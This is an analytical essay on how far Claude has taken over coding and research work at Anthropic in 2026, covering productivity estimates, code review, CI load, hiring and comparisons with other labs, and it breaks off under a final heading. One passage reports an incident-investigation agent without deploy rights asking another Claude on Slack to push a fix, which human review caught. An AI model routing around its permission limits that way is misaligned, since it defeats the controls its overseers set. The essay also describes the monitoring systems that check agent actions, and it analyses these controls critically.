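The four-year estimate is plausible. It comes to about 1,000 working days, or a little over a day per fix, for someone who has to understand unfamiliar code before changing it. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so Claude didn't save four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic got fixes that it hadn't previously considered worth that much time.

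A person with a few weeks to spare would probably have fixed the most common errors first and stopped when the rest no longer seemed worth the trouble. If a few faults caused most of the errors, that could have brought much of the benefit. Claude's advantage would then be in fixing the many rare faults, which take most of the work and matter least to any one customer.

Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the estimate was more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI similarly warns that these estimates are only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

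It would be better to value the 800 fixes by how much harm the errors had caused. Customers would have noticed a thousandfold drop in errors if one request in a thousand used to fail, but the same improvement would hardly matter if errors were already extremely rare. Anthropic doesn't give the original error rate or say how many hours the engineer spent supervising. With both figures, one could compare the benefit with the human time it took, which would measure productivity much better than the hypothetical four years.

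### Are the models improving faster?

Models are Anthropic's most important product, so they should improve faster if its staff really get much more done. METR investigated this from August to October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

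The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025, shortly before Davos.

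Anthropic's own account had been slightly more cautious. In a public document in August, it said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Readers of the public version can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

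It's possible to work backwards from METR's figure to the staff, though only roughly. In the Redwood Research post, two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs. If AI makes staff *L* times as fast, progress overall speeds up by a factor of

⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓.

With *L* at 4, that gives 1.75. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which implies an *L* of nearly 4. In that case, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March might have been about right by October, when they had stronger models. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and over that range the formula gives an *L* from about 1.7 to 9.

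## Who checks the code, and is it any good?

By the summer of 2026, Claude was reading proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they could be merged, and people focused on reviewing the critical parts. Many staff thought Claude's code was by then about as good as human-written code. No outsider has tested that, and Anthropic's main measure of success relies on Claude's own judgment.

### How good Anthropic thinks the code is

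One of Anthropic's two measures of quality is the share of sessions on the most open-ended tasks that Claude judged to have succeeded without corrections. That share rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term, but a rise this large probably means that engineers were getting what they asked for with much less steering. It doesn't show that the code was sound, because a session ends long before most hidden faults come to light, and code that crashes a month later can still count as a success. An engineer who stops reading carefully also makes fewer corrections, which would raise the success rate even if the code hadn't improved. Wrong answers are also harder to recognise in these tasks because, by Anthropic's definition, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

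Anthropic has checked some of the other labels that models give to sessions. In its study of 400,000 sessions, automatic logs recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a model had labelled as creating or modifying code. Logs can't confirm success in the same way. To do that, Anthropic would have to follow the code for months after the merge and count the faults in Claude's code and people's code separately.

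The other measure is staff opinion. Many employees believed that Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Quality here means that another engineer can understand the code and build on it. The June paper says that staff don't fully agree, but a highlighted line states the majority view as fact. The paper gives no numbers for either side and doesn't say whether anyone compared code samples without knowing who had written them.

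People who work with the code every day are well placed to notice if it's a mess. But by mid-2026 they saw little new handwritten code, so some were probably comparing Claude's work with code they remembered people writing. Many of them thought that in late 2025 Claude wrote worse code than they did, and this view is more persuasive because it's unfavorable to their company's product. So when Amodei spoke at Davos, some engineers had just handed their coding to a model that many of their colleagues thought was a worse coder than they were.

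### Why people stopped reading everything

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anthropic's example is Sudoku, where anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated numbers. The Bun rewrite was similar, because tests could do much of the checking. But changes to a live service such as the Messages API are often quicker to write than to check.

Anthropic wrote in June that human review had become a new bottleneck, a case of Amdahl's law. Fiona Fung, director of engineering for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, describes the same shift on her teams in *Running an AI-native engineering org*. She writes that verification, code review and security now slow the Claude Code team down, while writing code, writing tests and reorganising old code rarely do.

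Other engineering leaders often ask Fung how people keep up with reviewing so much code. She mostly answers that they no longer try to review all of it. Claude checks the style, looks for bugs, fixes them and adds tests. Fung still wants lawyers to decide how much legal risk to accept, specialists to read code that affects security, and product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is any good. She expects this division of work to change with each new model.

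Some changes now arrive without anyone asking for them. O'Reilly reports that one of Cat Wu's colleagues set up Claude Code to look for user feedback that had gone a day without a response and open a pull request for it. Wu learned of this when her Claude found that his had already fixed a problem she was about to work on.

Anthropic (2026) reports about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, reading 2,500 changes a day would take 52 people working full-time, and reading 30,000 would take 625.

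The September number appears to be a record, not an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes an Anthropic chart that peaks at 30,401 changes on 9 September, after about 17,000 a day early that month. Between late May and mid-July, Anthropic replaced pull requests almost completely with "change requests" in a new review system called Antique. If engineers now divide the same work into smaller pieces, the count has risen faster than the amount of code to read. Even so, reading 17,000 changes a day would take about 350 people working full time.

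### What happens to a change now

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, explains what replaced general human review.

While Claude writes code, a plugin has it look for common security weaknesses, and the team's standing instructions warn it against mistakes that earlier agents made. When the pull request opens, several review agents read it. Each checks for one narrow type of problem and has access to information about past incidents. Conventional scanning programs add their own comments. Other tests check rules that must always hold, such as that no user can read another's data, and these tests can trigger a manual review.

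How much a person then does depends on the risk. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. On Wu's team, according to AI Engineer, designated owners must approve any change to critical areas such as the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model's behaviour. The team relies more on automated review for what Willison calls the "outer layers" of the product. Claude can approve changes to lower-risk code itself. Anthropic logs the reasons, and people later review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes.

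Clinton writes that engineers own "final approval", but later in the article refers to code that Claude both reviews and merges. Anthropic's *Claude on call* says that every pull request has a named human owner and needs approval before it merges, but it doesn't say that a person has to give the approval. By these accounts, someone is always responsible for a change, but perhaps no person has read it.

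The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments from reviewers has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton credits a rule requiring an agent to write a proof that the problem it found is real, which made people more confident in the findings. The rule should reduce false alarms, but Clinton doesn't say how many of the comments were right.

### Claude checking Claude

Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer on old code. If the tool had reviewed every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused problems on claude.ai, the company's chat website. The company's checks at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be an improvement.

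But the test mostly measured how well Claude finds people's mistakes. Anthropic writes that the engineers behind that code are among the best in the world and that Claude is catching what they missed. Claude may be worse at finding faults in its own code. A model that misunderstands how a database behaves may write code based on that misunderstanding and then approve it for the same reason.

More reviewers help only if they miss different faults. Suppose each of five reviewers catches a third of the faults. Together they would catch about 87% (1 − (2/3)⁵) if their misses were unrelated, but only a third if they all missed the same ones.

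Clinton says that narrow review agents "do not share biases and blindspots", which is partly right. An agent told to look only for leaks of customer data will examine code that a general reviewer might skim, and an agent that hasn't seen the author's reasoning is less likely to be persuaded by it. But if the agents run on the same model, they learned about software from the same training, so they probably share some biases and blindspots. Anthropic hasn't published anything that shows how much they overlap.

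A similar worry is that Claude might favor Claude's work when it acts as a judge. Some evidence against this comes from an experiment on research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that knew how the session had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't always side with the model. But the judge had hindsight, which a reviewer of new code lacks.

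Automated reviewers can also raise too many objections. Anthropic often has one model look for flaws in another's work, a method called adversarial review. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company calls it "incredibly effective in many ways" but also "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from overcomplicating parts of a system to address problems that might never occur.

Clinton's team tests new review agents before relying on them. At first, a person must approve an agent's comments, and the team tries to get malicious changes past the agent. Clinton gives no results from these tests, but describes one failure elsewhere in the system. Anthropic had an agent that could investigate incidents but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the agent contacted another Claude that could write code on Slack and asked it to push the fix. Human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded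 that an agent's limits must cover which other agents it can reach, because it may be able to use their permissions.

### The testing overload of 2026

Automated tests do some of the checking that people no longer have time for, but in 2026 Anthropic had trouble running them fast enough. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI*, published that September, describes how this happened.

Engineers with coding agents opened more pull requests, and smaller ones. Each had to go through continuous integration, usually again after every revision. Tests had also become easier to write, and their number grew about tenfold. These increases multiply, so a company that has six times as many pull requests and runs ten times as many tests on each needs sixty times as much testing.

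Anthropic avoided some of this work with test impact analysis, which identifies the tests a change could affect and skips the others. A fix to an export button, for instance, shouldn't need the billing tests. Even so, the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months. Galbraith (2026) explains in *CI is changing* that the service that chose the tests couldn't keep up, so Anthropic often reran tests unnecessarily. Galbraith's company sells CI services and so has an interest in the subject, but the 25-fold figure is Anthropic's own.

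Anthropic's engineers patched the service three times before they found a lasting solution, which required changing the design. The growth rate helps explain why patches weren't enough. A 25-fold rise in six months means the load doubles about every five and a half weeks. A repair that doubled the service's capacity would last less than six weeks, and one that quadrupled it would last about eleven.

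Git, the program Anthropic used to store its code and track changes to it, was also under strain. CI alone was making about 25 million copies of the code a day. A compressed copy takes up more than 25 gigabytes, so fetching a full copy each time would have meant moving over 600 million gigabytes a day. Seven people built a replacement called Scion, and the company finished moving to it in five months. Anthropic says that removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code. It can relieve this kind of bottleneck with better software and more computers, but it can't make people read code ten times as fast.

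Skipping tests is also risky, because a change that never ran a test looks the same as one that passed it. Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the CI team, says a colleague noticed at ten one night that roughly 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that a setting someone had turned on that morning had made the tests disappear. The colleague reversed the change, and three minutes later Claude reported that the error rate was back to normal.

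Claude now usually investigates such failures first. It posts its initial analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, though Malhotra says it isn't always right the first time. In the case of the missing tests, Claude found the cause after a person noticed that something was wrong.

### Failures in public

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. A release of the tool included a source map, a file that helps programmers trace faults back to the original code, and outsiders used it to recover that code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no customer data or credentials had leaked. Cherny said the release process included a manual step that should have been better automated.

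Nobody has shown that code written by Claude caused the leak. Claude may have written some of the packaging settings, but Anthropic says the mistake was in a step that a person still did by hand.

That spring, users also complained that Claude Code had got worse. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 sessions that showed a decline from her earlier results. Anthropic's tests had not shown a decline, and its staff couldn't at first reproduce the problem.

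On 23 April, Anthropic published an explanation with three causes:

| Date of the change | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong | Was AI-written code shown to be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claude Code reasoned less by default, so that it would respond faster | Users got worse answers than they wanted | No, this was a product decision |
| 26 March | Claude Code discarded old reasoning when a user came back after more than an hour | A bug made it keep discarding reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful | No, Anthropic didn't say who wrote the faulty code |
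| 16 April | New instructions told Claude to be briefer | The quality of its coding fell | No, the fault was in the instructions |

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Only the second was an ordinary programming error. Claude probably wrote the faulty code, since it was writing about 90% of Claude Code's code in January, but this is a guess based on that average.

The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and tests. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is only one case, but it suggests that a newer Claude model can catch bugs that an older one misses. That helps less when the newest model writes the code, because there is no better one to review it.

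A list of failures doesn't show whether Claude's code is worse than people's. Once Claude writes nine lines in ten, most faulty lines can be Claude's even if it makes fewer mistakes per line. Users may also see more failures because there is more code. If engineers merge eight times as many lines at the same fault rate per line, there will be eight times as many faults. To separate these effects, Anthropic would need to publish its incident rate over time and who wrote the faulty code.

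### Can people who no longer write code still judge it?

The remaining human reviewers have to be able to recognise a bad change. This worry underlies what Anthropic called the "paradox of supervision" in its 2025 study. For that study, Anthropic asked staff about their skills but didn't test them. In January 2026, it published an experiment that did test programmers, though not its own engineers.

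For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once when each spends much of its time waiting. Each programmer had to build two features with Trio and then take a quiz on it. While they built the features, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution if asked. Nobody could use AI during the quiz.

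The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group without it. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some had spent several minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, which is probably the part of the quiz closest to reviewing code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while building the features and had to work out the causes themselves.

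How people used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Those who mostly left the coding or debugging to it averaged less than 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% or more. But each group had only a few people, and they had chosen their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning Trio to begin with.

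The experiment measured how much people learned about something new in about an hour, not whether an engineer with ten years' experience forgets how to recognise bad code after a year of not writing any. It also used a chat assistant. A coding agent such as Claude Code leaves the user with even less to do, so the effect on learning might be larger, though Shen and Tamkin didn't test that.

The closest parallel at Anthropic is an engineer new to Rust whose team moves to it from Python while Claude writes the Rust. That engineer has to judge code in a language they learned mostly by reading Claude's code. Experience still helps, because a design that loses customers' data is bad in any language, but some mistakes are specific to Rust.

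Senior engineers at many companies write little code and still review it well, though they first spent years writing and repairing it. Someone who supervises agents may also read more code in a month than they used to in a year, but reading is good practice only if it's careful, which is difficult when thousands of changes arrive every day.

Anthropic could test this directly. Clinton's team already tries to get malicious changes past its AI reviewers. The company could put harmless but realistic faults into changes that people review, and see whether engineers who still write code catch more of them than those who have stopped. It could then repeat the test a year later.

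## What do the engineers still do, and does Anthropic still need them?

In 2026, Anthropic's engineers still chose which problems to work on, designed systems and the checks on them, judged the results and decided what to deploy. The company was also still hiring engineers. Its technical staff more than doubled in about a year, but juniors made up a much smaller share of new hires than before.

### From a fix to a goal

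In its June 2026 paper, Anthropic describes three levels of task that staff take on as they gain experience. A new employee carries out a fix someone else has specified, such as repairing the export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method. The most senior people choose the goals, such as what a team should build next quarter.

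By then Claude could often do the first two kinds of work, but Anthropic wrote that large gaps remained between Claude and skilled people in the third, choosing goals. Much of the work that staff kept for themselves in August 2025, such as high-level planning, is of this third kind.

Claude does best when someone has already fixed the goal and a way to measure success. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so real training runs won't get 52 times faster.

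In a larger project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour.

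The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Those rules were a large contribution, because agents can try hundreds of ideas unsupervised only if they have a reliable way to check which ones worked. Teams have no comparable scoring rule for deciding what to build next quarter.

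Anthropic says AI research rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Most progress, it says, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. This is a fair point about the volume of work, but choosing between experiments becomes a bigger job when they take less effort to run. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

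### Can Claude choose the next step?

Research involves many decisions about what to try next that are smaller than a whole project but larger than a single fix. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using 129 detours from research sessions between January and March 2026. The sessions dealt with open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. A Claude judge with the benefit of hindsight compared models' suggestions with the researcher's choice.

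The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%. With only 129 moments, either figure could be off by about eight percentage points by chance, so Claude probably improved, but it's hard to say by how much.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice had turned out badly. Even so, the judge didn't rate Opus 4.5's idea as better in about half the cases. Anthropic discloses this selection and doesn't present the test as a fair contest between people and models.

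Combining the 64% with the result for the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, where the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, shows when following Claude would pay off. If a share *q* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong choices, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of the time. This reaches 50% when *q* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to be going wrong at about two thirds of their decisions before Claude's choices were as good as theirs overall. This is only a rough guide, because most real decisions fall somewhere between the two groups and the 20% isn't a figure for Mythos Preview alone.

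A researcher on a detour usually doesn't know it yet. Someone who always took Claude's advice would avoid some detours but also abandon many good ideas. The best results would come from a person who can tell whether Claude's suggestion or their own is better, which takes the same judgement the test was trying to measure.

### Looking after the agents

Engineers who no longer type code still have plenty of work, because the agents need their direction. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, adds that in interactive sessions the agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give instructions, confirm a result or choose a direction.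 If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for only a little over one hour per human hour.

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even employees outside the technical departments would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many employees have responded by doing what the researchers call "meta-work", such as writing standing instructions, building dashboards to monitor agents and having agents check each other.

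According to 腾讯科技, meta-work rose from about 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in the autumn of 2025 to 22% the following spring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relies on a Guardian article, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time. That would be a much bigger change, since employees also work outside Claude sessions. The share of sessions is probably correct, because Anthropic based the figure on summaries of chats.

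In an April 2026 staff survey, 20% of respondents said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026). One engineer compared it to minding children who all want attention at once. Technical staff also spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Anthropic attributes this to the importance of trust and accountability between people, though a company that has tripled in size would probably have more meetings anyway.

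Oversight of the agents is mostly automatic, with people handling the most serious cases. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that one system checks agents' actions before they run. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or at least 20,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. For the rest, people mainly decide how the monitoring works and what counts as serious.

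### The R&D Automation Index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic also published an index intended to measure how much of its model development Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, connects the timing to Amodei's call a few days earlier for the leading AI companies to slow down together.

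The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. In between, AI first assists people, then collaborates with them, then leads the work. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, including 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

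By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, so in roughly two thirds of it Claude and a person worked together without Claude leading.

The middle category, collaborating, could cover very different jobs. It includes an engineer who spends an afternoon working out a design with Claude, and perhaps also one who approves Claude's plan after a minute's thought. The engineers Amodei quoted at Davos could belong in either the collaborating or the leading category, depending on who made the important decisions.

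The sharp rise since February is more informative than the exact level, but both depend on Claude's judgement of its own role. Because the index relies on written records, it may also understate people's share of the work. An agent's work leaves detailed logs, while an engineer may decide to drop a project during a walk and record the decision in one line.

Measures that need no such judgement could reduce these problems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the capital share of research spending, roughly the proportion spent on things such as computers rather than people. A company's accountants could calculate that without asking a model, although the company might also spend more on computers simply to train larger models. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with wide access to its systems and data, who could check its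 grades against what staff do.

### More engineers, but a smaller share of juniors

Anthropic's hiring is better evidence of how much it needs people, since it pays for every engineer it hires. According to a report by Wilmers and colleagues, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14% in 2026. Their share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

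These are shares of a company that tripled in size in a year, 腾讯科技 reports, and the number of technical jobs was still rising. IT之家 puts the technical departments' share of all staff at 56%, down from 61%. If Anthropic had grown from 1,000 employees to 3,000, its technical staff would have grown from 610 to 1,680, and its junior technical staff from about 128 to 235.

By this estimate, Anthropic had more junior engineers and researchers than before, even though they made up a smaller part of the staff. The fall in the junior share is measured from early 2025 and the growth in staff from a later date, but counting growth from early 2025 would probably make both increases larger. But the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, so Anthropic would have had to triple its technical hiring to keep taking on as many juniors as before.

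Anthropic attributes much of its shift away from junior hiring to AI. In January 2026, the month Amodei spoke at Davos, staff in core technical departments began discussing whether they needed so many juniors, and advertisements for junior jobs had fallen especially sharply since December. By April, engineering and research teams were systematically giving junior posts less priority. That month, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

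The change was especially clear for performance engineers, who make software run faster. One interviewee said Claude had changed what the team needed from people almost overnight. This fits the test in which the speedup Claude achieved rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months, because making code faster has a clear goal and success is easy to measure.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a related reason for hiring experienced people. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". A senior researcher used to need a large team to try out ideas, and Claude can now do much of that work. The headline overstates the change in hiring, since about one in eleven technical hires was still a junior.

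Other causes may have contributed. Anthropic became much better known over this period, so it could probably attract senior people who would once have turned it down. A company that triples in size also needs people who can run teams and maintain large systems, with or without AI. Promotions also lower the junior share of existing staff, but not of new hires.

These other causes probably don't explain the whole fall. 腾讯科技 reports that the number of juniors grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. One would expect this if AI was reducing the need for juniors, whereas greater fame should have helped Anthropic attract senior candidates for every kind of job. The managers' answers also suggest that AI played a part, though a manager may find it easier to credit AI than to admit preferring experienced candidates.

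According to Bot Mutiny, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company that sells AI agents benefits if investors believe agents can replace staff. But Anthropic didn't have to publish figures about disappearing entry-level jobs, and doing so also invites criticism.

Anthropic has also changed what it looks for in technical candidates. Interviewers now place more emphasis on autonomy and judgement in their scorecards, and less on knowledge of a particular field. The share of these scorecards that mention skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% by 2026.

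At Davos, Amodei said he could foresee Anthropic needing "less and not more people" at the junior end and then at the intermediate level. As far as the shares and growth figures can show, the number of juniors hadn't fallen by October 2026, and Anthropic was adding mostly intermediate, senior and expert staff. It still wanted more engineers, though it needed fewer juniors for each engineer it hired.

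### Will the forecast come true?

Amodei also said at Davos that "we might be six to 12 months away" from models doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, end to end. That period runs from 20 July 2026 to 20 January 2027, and about six weeks of it remained in early December 2026.

He didn't say how to measure it, and the answer depends heavily on the measure. If an engineer used to do forty tasks a week and Claude now completes thirty of them, Claude is doing most of the tasks. But if the engineer still has to choose those thirty, explain them and check the results, Claude isn't doing most of the job end to end.

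Amodei was probably right about Anthropic by the looser measure. Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines in May, and Katelyn Lesse said in October that it wrote all of her team's code for building and maintaining its systems. Claude also did much of the testing, fault-finding and first review.

Code written by agents also seems to last. According to 腾讯科技, Anthropic compared it with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no statistically significant difference in how much of each had been deleted or reversed within 90 days. Bad code can survive longer than that, but this is stronger evidence than staff opinion. The comparison also confirms that some employees who used agents were still writing code by hand during the period studied.

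By the stricter measure, Claude had not reached the forecast by August. "End to end" is closest to the top two levels of the R&D Automation Index, which accounted for only 26% of the work that month. If the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, it would be just under half by 20 January. The share had changed quickly over the previous six months, so faster growth could take it past half. The index also covers research, so the share for software engineering alone could be higher or lower.

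The "maybe all" part of Amodei's claim is very unlikely to come true by the deadline. In August, Claude was doing none of the measured work without human involvement. METR looked at Anthropic's research between August and October. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's findings are stronger evidence than public benchmark scores because METR had access to internal evidence.

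The growth in engineering jobs is weaker evidence against the forecast than it appears. Anthropic may want more engineers if Claude makes each one more productive. That would hold only while the job has parts that Claude can't do. If Claude could do all of it, Anthropic could run more copies of Claude instead of hiring.

Amodei has since described both possibilities. In May he said that when people do only the remaining 10% of a job, that part "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). This is close to what happened at Anthropic in 2026, where engineers moved from writing code to directing agents. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

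In September he argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had already begun building the next generation of AI across the industry, and that developers should slow the growth of its abilities. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, summarises the essay. Anthropic expects a coordinated slowdown to change the numbers in its index. If one happens before 20 January, Claude's share of the work could fall short of the forecast because companies chose to limit it, even if the models could have done more.

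## Does the same hold outside Anthropic?

After Amodei described his engineers at Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate than some other work, partly because people can verify the output. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said natural science is harder because a researcher may need to run an experiment, which takes longer, to find out whether a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics is right. He also thought it was much harder for a model to come up with the question or theory in the first place.

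This argument also applies outside Anthropic. Any company can test its code, so its engineers should be able to leave the writing to a model. But tests check only part of what matters. Engineers can test whether a new payroll program gives the same totals as the old one, but not whether anyone wants its new features. If Hassabis is right, AI-written code should spread quickly to other companies while the amount of useful software grows more slowly, and by late 2026 there was good evidence of both.

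### OpenAI

An OpenAI researcher who posts on X under the pseudonym Roon made almost the same claim as Amodei's engineers. According to Nolan, he wrote in January 2026, "100%, I don't write code anymore," and added that programming had "always sucked". This is one person's account of his own work, and the pseudonym makes it harder to check than Cherny's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the whole research organisation but doesn't give a figure for how much code people still write by hand. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 hours for every hour a person worked. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Anthropic's ratio in August was six to one, but it covered a different group of staff and may have included time that agents spent waiting.

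OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

This figure doesn't contradict Roon, because a researcher can intervene without writing code, for example by correcting a plan. But it does show that people often had to steer the agents through longer tasks. At Anthropic, 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded without corrections in May. The two figures don't show whose agents need more help, because the companies chose their tasks differently and may not count the same things as interventions.

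OpenAI seems to have changed at about the same time as Anthropic. In Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's Codex team, about 1% of contributors' working days in late 2025 produced more work than an unaided engineer could do in 24 hours. The share rose to 5% in the first quarter of 2026, shortly after Cherny stopped writing code.

### Google, Microsoft and the surveys

Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), published in April, reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approved. According to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026), the share had been 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, and Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's 75% by the middle of 2026. Google doesn't explain how it counts, so a line that an engineer accepts from an autocomplete tool might count the same as one that an agent writes unaided.

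Microsoft's figure dates from April 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was generating about 30% of the company's code. Salesforce gave a similar number. Coding agents were new then, so neither figure is strong evidence about late 2026. *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'* (Hale, 2026) reports a more recent claim, from September 2026, but that claim doesn't measure how much of the company's code AI writes.

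Surveys of programmers give lower shares. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes one by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. Sonar's figure can include code that a person mostly wrote. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a share of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. EconoTimes notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

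None of these figures measures how many engineers have stopped writing code. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell coding tools, so they have the same interest as Anthropic in reporting high numbers.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

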